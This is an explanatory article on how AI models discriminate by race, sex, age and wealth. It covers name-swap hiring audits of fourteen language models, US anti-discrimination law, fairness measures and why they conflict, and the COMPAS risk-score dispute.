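# Discrimination by AI models across gender, race, age and wealth: measurement, harm, remedies and the loss of public research

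## What discriminatory model behaviour is and how it arises

An AI model is software that has learned from data, and it discriminates when it treats people differently, or serves them worse, along lines such as race, sex, age or wealth. Employers use these models to screen job applicants, lenders use them to score borrowers, and patients and members of the public ask them for advice. Research on the subject draws on labour economics, computer science and anti-discrimination law, and takes much of its vocabulary from the last.

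*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gives a simple example from hiring. The researchers built pairs of job applications with the same schooling, past jobs, age and sex. The two applications differed only in the name, which was distinctively Black in one and distinctively White in the other. The names came from lists that economists had used to test human employers. The researchers told GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, to act as a hiring manager and decide whether to offer each applicant a phone interview, answering yes or no. In most of the 24,024 pairs, both applicants got the same answer. In 953 pairs only the White-named applicant got a yes, and in 443 only the Black-named applicant did.

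The 443 pairs show that changing the name could flip the answer in either direction, so a single flipped pair proves little about race. The stronger evidence is that the model favoured the White name in 510 more pairs than it favoured the Black name. This produced a callback gap, the difference in the rate of being advanced, of 2.1 percentage points. The 13 newer models in the same test showed either no significant gap or a gap in favour of Black-named applicants, so the 2.1-point gap describes only one old model.

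### Models and legal terms

A predictive model, such as one used for credit scoring, turns data about a person into a score or a yes-or-no recommendation. The developer chooses what the model should predict, called the target, and supplies past cases with recorded outcomes. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is an AI system that is trained on text and answers requests in words. It first learns from large amounts of text, with no target such as "good employee", and then goes through post-training, which shapes how it behaves. A language model can also do a predictive model's job, as GPT-3.5-turbo did when it answered yes or no about an applicant. But a bias in its answers arises differently from a bias in a credit score, and probably needs a different remedy.

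A protected group is a set of people who share a trait that the law forbids discriminating on. Women are a protected group under US employment law. A proxy is a piece of data that stands in for a group trait, as a postcode does for race in a segregated city. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of group membership, as when an employer rejects an application because a woman sent it. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that looks neutral disadvantages one group more than another without sufficient justification. A minimum height for an office job would have a disparate impact, because it excludes more women than men and has nothing to do with the work.

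Disparate treatment and disparate impact require different tests. Researchers can look for something close to disparate treatment by swapping the names on identical applications. This test will miss a model that marks down every applicant with a career break, regardless of name, even if that rule turns away far more women than men. Records of real applicants and their outcomes can reveal this disparity.

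### Three kinds of harm

The most obvious harm is being denied something, such as a job, a loan or a place at a school. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) follows earlier research in calling this an allocative harm, and separates it from representational harm, in which a system demeans or stereotypes a group. Its example is a search engine that shows advertisements about criminal records more often when someone searches for an African American name. The advertisements spread a stereotype even if nobody acts on them, and they also cause allocative harm if a lender sees one and refuses a loan.

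Worse service is hard to classify as either outright denial or insult. Voice software that mishears one accent more than another, for example, works less well for some of its users. Smith (2025), in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, reports that ChatGPT responded with less comprehension and more condescension to people who wrote in varieties of English other than standard American and British. Worse service can also lead to denial. Smith points out that if a chatbot is the only way to reach a public benefits office, people who get worse answers from it may get worse access to the benefits.

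### How a difference enters a system

Suresh and Guttag imagine two engineers. One builds a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's, so she collects more photographs of women and the errors fall. The other builds a model that predicts which job candidates are suitable, using ratings that people gave to earlier candidates. His model underrates women, and collecting many more records of women doesn't change this. The smile detector was trained on too few photographs of women, whereas the hiring model was trained on ratings from people who marked women down, and the additional ratings had the same bias. Describing both problems as "biased data" doesn't help an engineer fix either, because the term doesn't distinguish between their causes.

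A system built on accurate data can still reproduce differences between groups that past decisions created. Suresh and Guttag note that women were 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives in 2018. An image search for "CEO" that matched this figure would be accurate but would also reinforce the idea that chief executives are men. Google changed its results to show more women. Language models absorb similar patterns from text on the internet. Generative systems can also exaggerate the patterns they absorb. Smith reports that when researchers asked image generators for pictures of financial analysts, only 16% of the pictures included women, who hold about 44% of those jobs in the United States.

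People disagree about when such a pattern counts as bias, partly because they disagree about the world rather than the software. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines historical bias as a case where some quality relevant to the task depends on a sensitive trait although "in principle it should not". Applying this definition requires an assumption about the groups that data about the model cannot settle. Someone who believes that groups are equal in underlying ability will attribute a recorded gap to unequal opportunity or faulty measurement, while someone who takes the records at face value will see the same gap as a legitimate ground for different outcomes.

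The harm from a badly chosen target is harder to notice. Developers of policing software want to predict crime, but their data records arrests. Police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, so the same conduct leads to more arrests there, and a model that predicts arrests perfectly will overstate the danger from the people who live there. More data will not help, because errors that run in one direction for one group do not average out as cases accumulate, as random errors tend to. Such errors can also reinforce themselves. In another of Suresh and Guttag's examples, supervisors watch one group of factory workers more closely, record more mistakes as a result, and take the record as a reason to watch them even more closely.

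Some models, like the smile detector, have too little data on a group. Data from smartphone apps, for example, under-represent older and lower-income people, who are less likely to own a smartphone. Random sampling may not fix the problem, because a group that makes up 5% of the population will make up only about 5% of the sample, and the model's estimates for its members will be less reliable. Developers may not notice these errors if the group is also a small share of the test data. In two standard collections of test photographs for face analysis, dark-skinned women appeared in 7.4% and 4.4% of the images, so a product could fail badly on them with very little effect on its overall score.

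In language models, discrimination can also arise during post-training. Developers use this stage to make a model helpful and to discourage offensive answers, which may weaken a pattern learned from text, leave it unchanged, or reverse it. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training explains why the newer models in their test no longer favoured White names. This is plausible, but the evidence is mainly timing. They compared finished models, which also differ in size and training text, and did not isolate the effect of any one stage.

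The last step is the institution's use of the output. Courts have based the length of sentences partly on tools designed only to predict future offending. A judge or recruiter may also trust a score too much, or follow it only when it confirms a hunch. The resulting decisions become training data for the next model.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, divides AI bias into three kinds in its AI Risk Management Framework: systemic, computational and statistical, and human-cognitive. It notes that each can occur without prejudice or discriminatory intent.

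### Why deleting the race or sex field does not work

The obvious precaution is to remove the sensitive column from the data. In an invented example, a lender used to approve 70% of White applicants and 50% of equally qualified Black applicants, wherever they lived. The town has two postcodes of equal size, one 80% Black and 20% White and the other 80% White and 20% Black. The lender now deletes race and trains a predictive model on its old decisions, with postcode as the only input.

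The past approval rate is 54% in the mostly Black postcode (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 70) and 66% in the other, and these rates become the applicants' scores. Black applicants then score 56.4 on average and White applicants 63.6. The gap has shrunk from 20 points to about 7, though a further proxy, such as first name, would widen it again. If the lender then approves everyone who scores above 60, it rejects everyone in the first postcode and accepts everyone in the second. It therefore approves 20% of Black applicants and 80% of White applicants, a gap of 60 points, compared with 20 when it could see race.

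Written applications contain many proxies besides a postcode. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) took anonymised résumés and added cues that a real one might contain: a name and title, pronouns, memberships, a language, and adjectives that people tend to use for men or for women. The résumés never stated the applicant's race, yet four language models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions as intended in at least 98.5% of answers. They did so for only 8% of the White versions, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. Removing the name does not make a résumé anonymous. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites earlier work in which nine language models still inferred demographic identity from the prose of résumés stripped of identifying details.

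Many proxies carry information that the job requires, so an employer that removed them all would lose that information too. Fluent Arabic, for example, can suggest an applicant's background, but it is also a skill. In medicine, removing ethnicity or sex from a model can make it worse. Suresh and Guttag give the example of HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose diabetes. Its levels differ in complex ways by ethnicity and sex, so a single rule for everyone may suit nobody well. An employer that keeps no record of race or sex also cannot check whether its software rejects one group more often.

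### How the law treats the four traits

Race and sex have the broadest protection in the United States. *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* (published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, EEOC) is the main federal statute on jobs. It applies to employers with at least 15 employees and covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Other federal statutes protect race and sex in lending and housing. Title VII forbids disparate treatment outright. For disparate impact, the claimant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity, and the employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". A claimant can also win by pointing to an alternative practice that the employer refuses to adopt. Even to reduce a disparity, employers may not adjust the scores of employment tests, or set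 different pass marks, by race or sex. This would limit what an employer can do with a model's scores if a court regards them as such a test.

Protection against age discrimination is narrower and applies mostly at work. The federal age discrimination statute covers people over 40 in hiring, dismissal, pay and benefits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA)*. Disparate impact claims are possible but easier to defeat. According to the EEOC's (2012) summary, the Supreme Court ruled that an employer is not liable when a "reasonable factor other than age" accounts for the impact, which is an easier standard to meet than business necessity. Protection outside employment is less consistent, though the Equal Credit Opportunity Act includes age, with exceptions.

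Neither employment statute covers wealth, and the Constitution adds little protection. In a 1973 case about school funding in Texas, the Supreme Court held that wealth is not a "suspect classification" and so applied only minimal scrutiny to the state's system (Lewis, 2022, *San Antonio Independent School District v. Rodriguez*). The annotated Constitution reproduced in FindLaw's *Equal Protection Cases Based on Wealth* says more cautiously that wealth is "not always" such a classification. The equal protection clause also binds states, not private companies. Credit law does stop lenders from refusing people because their income comes from public assistance, but turning down applicants who earn too little is ordinary lending practice.

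Research has tended to focus on the traits that the law protects. Keita and colleagues list nine earlier studies of language models in hiring, though this is not a full survey. The traits varied in those studies include race, sex, nationality and disability, but not age or wealth. Some of the experiments may have varied wealth unintentionally, because names also convey education and income, so a test that compares Black and White names can be partly a test of class.

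The rules on disparate impact are in dispute. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced an opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressured employers into racial discrimination. Under the opinion, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose, and the claimant must always identify an equally effective alternative that produces less disparity. The text of Title VII makes identifying such an alternative only one of two ways for a claimant to win. In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule in April 2026 that, for the first time in nearly 50 years, interprets the credit statute as not covering disparate impact, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The rule took effect in July.

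Title VII itself has not changed, and private claimants and state agencies can still enforce its disparate-impact provisions, as the National Law Review notes. Gao and colleagues report that, also in June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose software screens applicants for many large companies, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Applicants have no comparable claim for discrimination based on poverty itself. Their best legal argument is usually disparate impact, that a rule which keeps out the poor also keeps out more members of a protected group.

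## The measures of fairness and why they conflict

A disparate-impact claim starts with a comparison between two groups. For software that gives yes-or-no answers about people, one could compare how often each group gets a yes, how often the software is wrong about each group, or how often a yes is correct for each group. The same software can be fair by one of these measures and unfair by another.

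In the formulas below, G is a person's group, and a and b are two such groups. D = 1 means the software's answer is yes, and Y = 1 means the thing it predicts is true, for example that a borrower will repay. S is a score. P(D = 1 | G = a) is the share of group a that gets a yes. A yes is good for a loan applicant but bad for a defendant whom a tool rates as dangerous.

### Four measures

Equal selection rates, which researchers also call demographic parity or statistical parity, require that both groups get a yes equally often:

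P(D = 1 | G = a) = P(D = 1 | G = b)

The formula leaves out Y, so biased records, such as ratings from managers who marked women down, cannot distort it. But the measure can fail the best-qualified members of the group it is meant to help, because an employer could satisfy it by choosing men carefully and women at random, at the same rate. Even a perfect predictor violates the measure when base rates (the share of each group for whom the predicted thing is true) differ, as *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) notes. For example, a flawless test for a disease that is more common in men would violate it. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers equal selection rates well suited to jobs and admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime.

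Equal error rates require the software to be wrong equally often about both groups. The standard version is "equalized odds", from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016):

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 0 and for y = 1

With y = 1, the formula compares true positive rates (TPR), the share of people with Y = 1 who get a yes. With y = 0, it compares false positive rates (FPR), the share of people with Y = 0 who get a yes. The false negative rate (FNR) is 1 − TPR. This measure guards against models that work well only on the majority, and a perfect predictor always passes it. A weaker version, equal opportunity, compares only the true positive rates and suits cases where wrongly rejecting someone is worse than wrongly accepting them. Both versions assume Y is correct, so if a biased manager recorded a capable woman as unsuitable,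 rejecting her counts as a correct decision.

Calibration requires that a score mean the same thing in every group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b), for every score s

Calibration requires that if 70% of White borrowers with a certain score repay, 70% of Black borrowers with that score repay too. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) points out that without calibration, a lender has a reason to read the same score differently depending on the borrower's race. Yet a calibrated score can be very crude. If 80% of one group repays and 60% of another, a lender could give everyone their group's repayment rate as a score. Each score would be accurate on average, but a reliable borrower in the second group could not earn a better one.

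Predictive parity is similar to calibration but applies to yes-or-no answers. It requires the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of yes answers that turn out to be right, to be equal across groups. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity once someone sets a cut-off, because the people above the cut-off may have higher scores on average in one group than in the other.

Counterfactual fairness concerns one person at a time. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner and colleagues, 2017) introduced it, and its formula, in the symbols used here, is:

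P(D(G←a) = d | X = x, G = a) = P(D(G←b) = d | X = x, G = a)

X stands for everything else known about the person, and D(G←b) is the answer the software would have given if the person had belonged to group b. To calculate this, an analyst needs a causal model, a diagram of which facts influence which others. The analyst infers the person's background circumstances from the known facts, then changes the group, recalculates everything the group influences, and runs the software again.

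A full counterfactual goes further than swapping the name on a job application, which changes nothing else in the application. It also requires estimating whether a woman who took a career break would have taken it if she had been a man, so it can detect a penalty for career breaks that a name swap misses.

The weak point of counterfactual fairness is its causal model. Someone must choose which imagined world is relevant, as *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) objects, and no dataset can confirm the choice. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) makes another criticism in its title. If background circumstances have the same distribution in both groups, and the software's answer depends only on them, it will approve both groups at the same rate. Counterfactual fairness would then share the faults of equal selection rates.

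### The US employment test

American employment practice uses a loose form of equal selection rates. The EEOC, the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice jointly adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* in 1978 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016). The guidelines' test compares the selection rate of "any race, sex, or ethnic group" with that of the group with the highest rate, but does not cover age or wealth (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discusses how existing requirements may apply to selection tools that use AI.

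If s1 is the highest selection rate and s2 is the rate of the group in question, then:

impact ratio = s2 / s1

A ratio below 0.8 counts as adverse impact under the guidelines, hence the name "four-fifths rule". A low ratio can also arise by chance when few people apply. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, therefore also require statistical significance, which they measure with a two-sample z-test. With n1 and n2 applicants in the two groups, the test first works out the overall selection rate q and then divides the gap by the amount of variation that chance would produce:

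q = (s1 × n1 + s2 × n2) / (n1 + n2)

z = (s1 − s2) / √( q × (1 − q) × (1/n1 + 1/n2) )

The gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96 or at most −1.96. If both groups had the same chance of selection, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur only about 5% of the time.

Suppose an employer's software advances 50 of 100 White applicants and 35 of 100 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70, which is below 0.8. The overall rate is 0.425 and z is about 2.15, so the employer fails both tests. With 40 applicants in each group and the same rates (20 and 14 people), the ratio is still 0.70, but z falls to about 1.36 and chance becomes a plausible explanation. With 10,000 applicants in each group and rates of 50% and 45%, z is about 7, so the gap is almost certainly real, but the employer passes the ratio test because the ratio is 0.90.

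*The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact*, a 2004 analysis, credits the rule with intuitive appeal but finds "many ambiguities" in its definition and use. Because the rule uses a ratio, a small gap in selection rates can fail while a larger one passes. Rates of 10% and 7% fail the 0.8 threshold, although they differ by three percentage points. Rates of 90% and 73% pass, although the software rejects 10% of one group and 27% of the other. The result also depends on which applications are counted, and Bommasani and colleagues argue for testing each job separately because pooled figures can hide gaps in particular jobs.

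The test does not measure whether the applicants were equally qualified. Qualifications are considered later, when the employer defends the practice as job-related. The guidelines may not last. Law360 reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on disparate impact. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the agency's chair expects a future proposal to address the issues the Justice Department raised about the Uniform Guidelines.

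### The COMPAS dispute

Employers and regulators can settle on one measure by convention, but criminal justice had no such convention when a public argument broke out in 2016 over COMPAS. This tool, from the company Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with what the defendants did over the next two years, and concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

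ProPublica based its case on error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants as high-risk, compared with 23% of White ones, as calculated from the figures in Chouldechova's reanalysis of 6,150 records. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated Black defendants as low-risk only about half as often as White ones. Even after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds of a high-risk rating among defendants who did not reoffend were 1.7 times as high for Black defendants as for White ones, down from 2.6 times before the adjustment.

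Northpointe replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, meaning that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for either race. Other critics of ProPublica showed that the scores were calibrated. Chouldechova's reanalysis confirmed both sides' figures. COMPAS was approximately calibrated and satisfied predictive parity at the disputed cut-offs, but its error rates were very unequal between the races. Raising the cut-off from 4 to 7, as some critics preferred, still left a significant imbalance in error rates.

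### Why no tool could have satisfied both sides

The reason is arithmetic. Let p be a group's base rate. In a group of N people, pN have Y = 1, and the tool correctly flags TPR × pN of them. If a share PPV of all flags is right, every correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones; at a PPV of 0.8, that is one wrong flag for every four correct ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people with Y = 0 gives the false positive rate:

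FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, the first factor differs and nothing else in the equation can make up for it. Take two invented groups of 1,000 defendants, with a PPV of 0.8 and a TPR of 0.8 in both:

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
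| Wrong flags | 100 | 40 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

The tool flags the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and its flags are equally reliable in each. But people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

A developer can close this gap only by giving something up. Lowering group A's false positive rate to 5% while keeping PPV at 0.8 would mean catching only 100 of its 500 reoffenders. Raising group B's rate to 20% at that PPV is impossible, because even a tool that caught every reoffender in group B would reach only 6.25%. The developer could instead accept a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. Group B would then have 160 correct flags and 160 wrong ones, so its flags would be right 50% of the time, compared with 80% in group A.

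Chouldechova's theorem generalizes this result. If base rates differ between groups, an imperfect tool with equal PPV must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both. In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. With equal PPV and TPR, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times higher for Black defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of White reoffenders. Chouldechova calculates that matching the White false positive rate while keeping PPV equal would have raised the false negative rate for Black defendants to about 70%.

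Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores with no cut-off applied. They set three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, the average score of people with Y = 1 is the same in both groups, and so is the average score of people with Y = 0. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose a group's average score is u for people with Y = 1 and v for people with Y = 0. Calibration requires the group's average score to equal its base rate, so p × u + (1 − p) × v = p, which rearranges to v = p × (1 − u + v). If u and v are the same in both groups but p is not, this can be true only when v = 0 and u = 1. Everyone with Y = 1 then scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, which is perfect prediction. The calculation holds however the scores were produced, so the theorem also applies to scores from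 a human panel.

### How much the conflict matters in practice

Both theorems concern exact equality, which few institutions need. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) examined what becomes possible if PPV, FPR and FNR may each differ slightly between groups. They counted the combinations of values that two groups could have, in steps of one percentage point. The count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance, all at equal base rates, to 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. With a five-point tolerance, many combinations were still possible when the base rates were less than 20 points apart. Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that approximate fairness also requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction, but their theorem doesn't specify how close these approximations must be. Chouldechova also found that letting PPV differ a little would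 have allowed a wide range of error rates for COMPAS.

Bell and colleagues then looked for fair selections in five real datasets. In Taiwanese loan records, where 21% of women and 24% of men were recorded as defaulting, a fair selection existed however many people the lender chose to flag. In Bangladeshi diabetes records, where the base rates were 90% for women and 45% for men, one existed only if the clinic selected between 5% and 10% of patients. In results from a Ukrainian school exam in German, where the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones, no fair selection existed. Splitting people by both race and sex can make a fair selection harder to find, because the largest gap in base rates can only stay the same or grow.

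These searches used the true outcomes, which a model in use does not have. They prove that a fair selection exists, but a developer still has to build a model that finds it. I think the result is a reason to try to satisfy several measures at once before declaring them incompatible.

When a choice between measures is unavoidable, the harm done by each kind of error is a sensible guide. Suppose judges give high-risk defendants three years and low-risk defendants one. Chouldechova's formula gives the average difference in sentence between Black and White defendants who would not have reoffended as the two extra years multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With the COMPAS figures, that comes to about five months. A false positive here deprives someone of liberty, which is a strong argument for comparing false positive rates.

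The priorities change when the people a model flags receive help. Bell and colleagues describe a school that predicts which pupils will fail ninth grade and offers them tutoring. A false positive wastes some tutoring, while a false negative leaves a struggling child without any, so the school should care most about equal false negative rates. Comparing harms does not settle every case, because they fall on different people. In court, a false positive harms the defendant, while a false negative may harm a future victim. Chouldechova cites estimates that put the cost of a false negative at anywhere from 2.6 to more than 15 times that of a false positive, a range wide enough to support very different policies.

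More fundamentally, the base rates may be wrong, because the COMPAS data record new arrests and many offenders are never caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures in which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If half the people in each of two groups reoffended, but police caught 80% of the reoffenders in the first group and 40% in the second, the recorded base rates would be 40% and 20%. A tool could be perfectly calibrated to those records and still overstate the first group's risk relative to the second's. Its error rates would also be misleading, because some of the second group's apparent false positives did reoffend.

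The theorems therefore describe a conflict within the recorded data, and a measure that depends on Y can be no more trustworthy than the record of Y. The true base rates may still differ, in Broward County or elsewhere. Equal selection rates avoid the problem because they don't depend on Y, but they ignore any real differences between groups as well as false ones.

### When the output is free text

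All of these formulas need a decision or a score, and most also need a correct answer to check it against. A language model that advises a patient or drafts a reference often gives neither a decision nor a score. Researchers can ask it for a yes or no, or for a number, and apply the formulas to that, but they are measuring its answer to a narrower question than most users ask.

Suppose a hundred men and a hundred women ask a chatbot whether to negotiate a job offer, and it tells all of them to do so. The selection rates are equal, even if the chatbot suggests lower salaries to the women, or gives the men a script and warns the women about seeming pushy. This yes-or-no measure would also miss the condescension that Smith describes towards people who write in non-standard English, and stereotypes in stories, which involve no decision about anyone.

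Counterfactual fairness adapts best to free text, since a researcher can change the user's stated group and compare the replies. But a language model can answer the same question differently each time, so the researcher needs many replies to each version to separate the effect of the group from ordinary variation. Some differences are also appropriate. For example, a model may need to ask a woman with abdominal pain whether she could be pregnant. The formulas don't specify which differences in content, tone or detail count as worse treatment, so someone has to decide.

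## Experiments that change only the name, race or sex

Researchers used these paired comparisons to test people long before they tested chatbots. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, trace the practice to the civil rights movement, when pairs of testers who looked and behaved alike but differed in race would ask about the same home or job. In a correspondence audit, researchers send out fictitious job applications instead of testers, give each application a name that signals race or sex, and count the replies. Because they assign the names at random, the applications in each group are equally good on average, and a gap too large for chance must come from the names.

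The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2004. They answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, and applications with White names drew 50% more callbacks than those with Black names (roughly 9.7% against 6.5%). Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. Gao and colleagues, who summarise both experiments, put the advantage for White names in the later one at 1.6 percentage points within the same employer.

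An employer who received the same résumé under two names would become suspicious, so audits of human employers usually have to vary other details too. A language model can judge each résumé in a separate request, with no memory of the other, so researchers can change only the name.

### Fourteen models and a one-word answer

Gao and colleagues modelled their audit on the Fortune 500 experiment. They used four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, or 24,024 pairs in total. They gave each model only the applicant's profile and the company, job title, place and date. They set the temperature to zero, so that each model gave its most likely answer instead of a random draw, and switched off the hidden reasoning of the GPT-5 models. To test for sex bias, they used male and female names of both races, which gave 48,048 pairs per model. The 14 models came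 from eight developers and date from May 2023 to April 2026.

In the table, a positive gap means White or male names got a yes more often. An asterisk marks a gap that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Model | Share of yes answers (race test) | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12* | +1.92* |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 | +0.11 |
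| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | −0.16 | −0.53* |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 | −0.68* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 | −5.80* |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | −0.37* | −0.03 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | −0.40* | no result |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61* | −1.85* |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67* | −0.18* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70* | −0.41* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04* | −2.12* |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04* | −0.63* |
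| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60* | −0.67* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01* | −0.84* |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, was the only one that significantly favoured White or male names. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names. Two of those results, for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast, lose significance under a stricter threshold that corrects for running 14 tests. Ten of the 12 later models with results on sex favoured women.

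In most pairs both applicants got the same answer, and those pairs add nothing to the gap. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the White-named applicant got a yes, c the number in which only the Black-named applicant did, and N the number of all pairs. Then:

callback gap = 100 × (b − c) / N

For GPT-3.5-turbo, where b is 953 and c is 443, this gives the gap of 2.12 points. McNemar's test checks whether b and c differ by more than chance would allow. If the name had no systematic effect, each split pair would be like a coin toss, equally likely to go to either applicant. The difference b − c would then average zero, with a variance of b + c. The test squares the difference and divides by that variance, after subtracting 1 because counts move in whole steps:

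χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo scores about 186. Swapping the name changed the answer of OpenAI's later GPT-oss-120b in twice as many pairs (2,803 against 1,396), but that model scores only about 0.5 because the changes favoured each race almost equally, with 1,382 pairs going to the White name and 1,421 to the Black one. The four pairs for each advertisement are not fully independent, so the researchers also ran a version of the test that treats each advertisement as one unit, and their conclusions did not change.

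### How large the gaps are in practice

A gap of a given size matters more when few applicants advance, and the impact ratio takes this into account. GPT-3.5-turbo said yes to about 92% of White-named applicants and 90% of Black-named ones, a ratio of 0.98. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest race gap, at about 40.5% for White names and 43.5% for Black names, a ratio of 0.93. Both ratios are well above the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. The human employers in Boston and Chicago had a gap of 3.2 points, close to Llama's, but they called back so few people that their ratio was 0.67, which fails the rule.

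Only one result in the table falls below 0.8. Claude 3 Haiku advanced about 28% of women and 22% of men, a ratio of 0.79.

GPT-3.5-turbo rejected Black-named applicants about a quarter more often than White-named ones. The gap was only two percentage points, but the model rejected few people overall. An employer that can interview only one applicant in ten would need a much stricter screener, and the gap might be larger or smaller with one.

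### GPT-3.5 gave other researchers different answers

The evidence for the reversal between generations comes from a single old model, GPT-3.5, and other audits of that model did not find the same bias. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. Each résumé had a randomly drawn name, experience, education and skills. Women scored 0.45 points higher than men, the opposite of what Gao and colleagues found.

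The result for race depended on sex. Black women scored 0.16 points above White women, while Black men scored 0.30 points below White men. Averaged over both sexes, the Black disadvantage was 0.07 points, so an audit that looked only at race would have nearly missed the penalty for Black men. Gao and colleagues report race gaps for men and women together, so a similar penalty could be hidden in their figures.

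These differences are tiny on a 100-point scale, but they matter near a cut-off. An employer that hired everyone who scored at least 80 would hire about 35% of applicants. Black men's chances would be 1.4 percentage points lower than those of similar White men, and Black women's 1.7 points higher. If the four groups were equal in size, the impact ratio between Black men and Black women would be about 0.91.

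The version that An and colleagues published in PNAS Nexus in 2025 covers five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), a summary by the researchers, all five favoured women. The summary attributes the penalty against Black men to "most models" in one passage and to all five in another. Either way, models from 2024 still marked down Black men, which is unexpected given the race figures of Gao and colleagues.

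*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, a 2024 study by Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, each with a résumé and the transcript of a video interview. The researchers made eight versions of each application by changing the name, pronouns and other clues to race and sex, and asked eight models for a hiring score from 1 to 5. The models generally gave modestly higher scores to women than to men, and to Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants than to White ones. The differences for GPT-3.5 were about average. The pattern held when the researchers replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia.

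Three research teams therefore found three different biases in GPT-3.5. OpenAI released several versions under that name, which cannot fully explain the disagreement, because *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two earlier résumé studies of the same version, one that found extensive race and sex bias and one that found none. The jobs, the résumés and the form of the answer all differed between studies, and any of these differences could have affected the results.

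Some models released before 2024 also treated minorities favourably. In 2023 Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic varied people's demographic details across 70 decision scenarios, and Salinas and colleagues summarise the result as a bias in favour of minorities. Gaebler and colleagues also tested two models from 2023, Claude 2 and Claude Instant.

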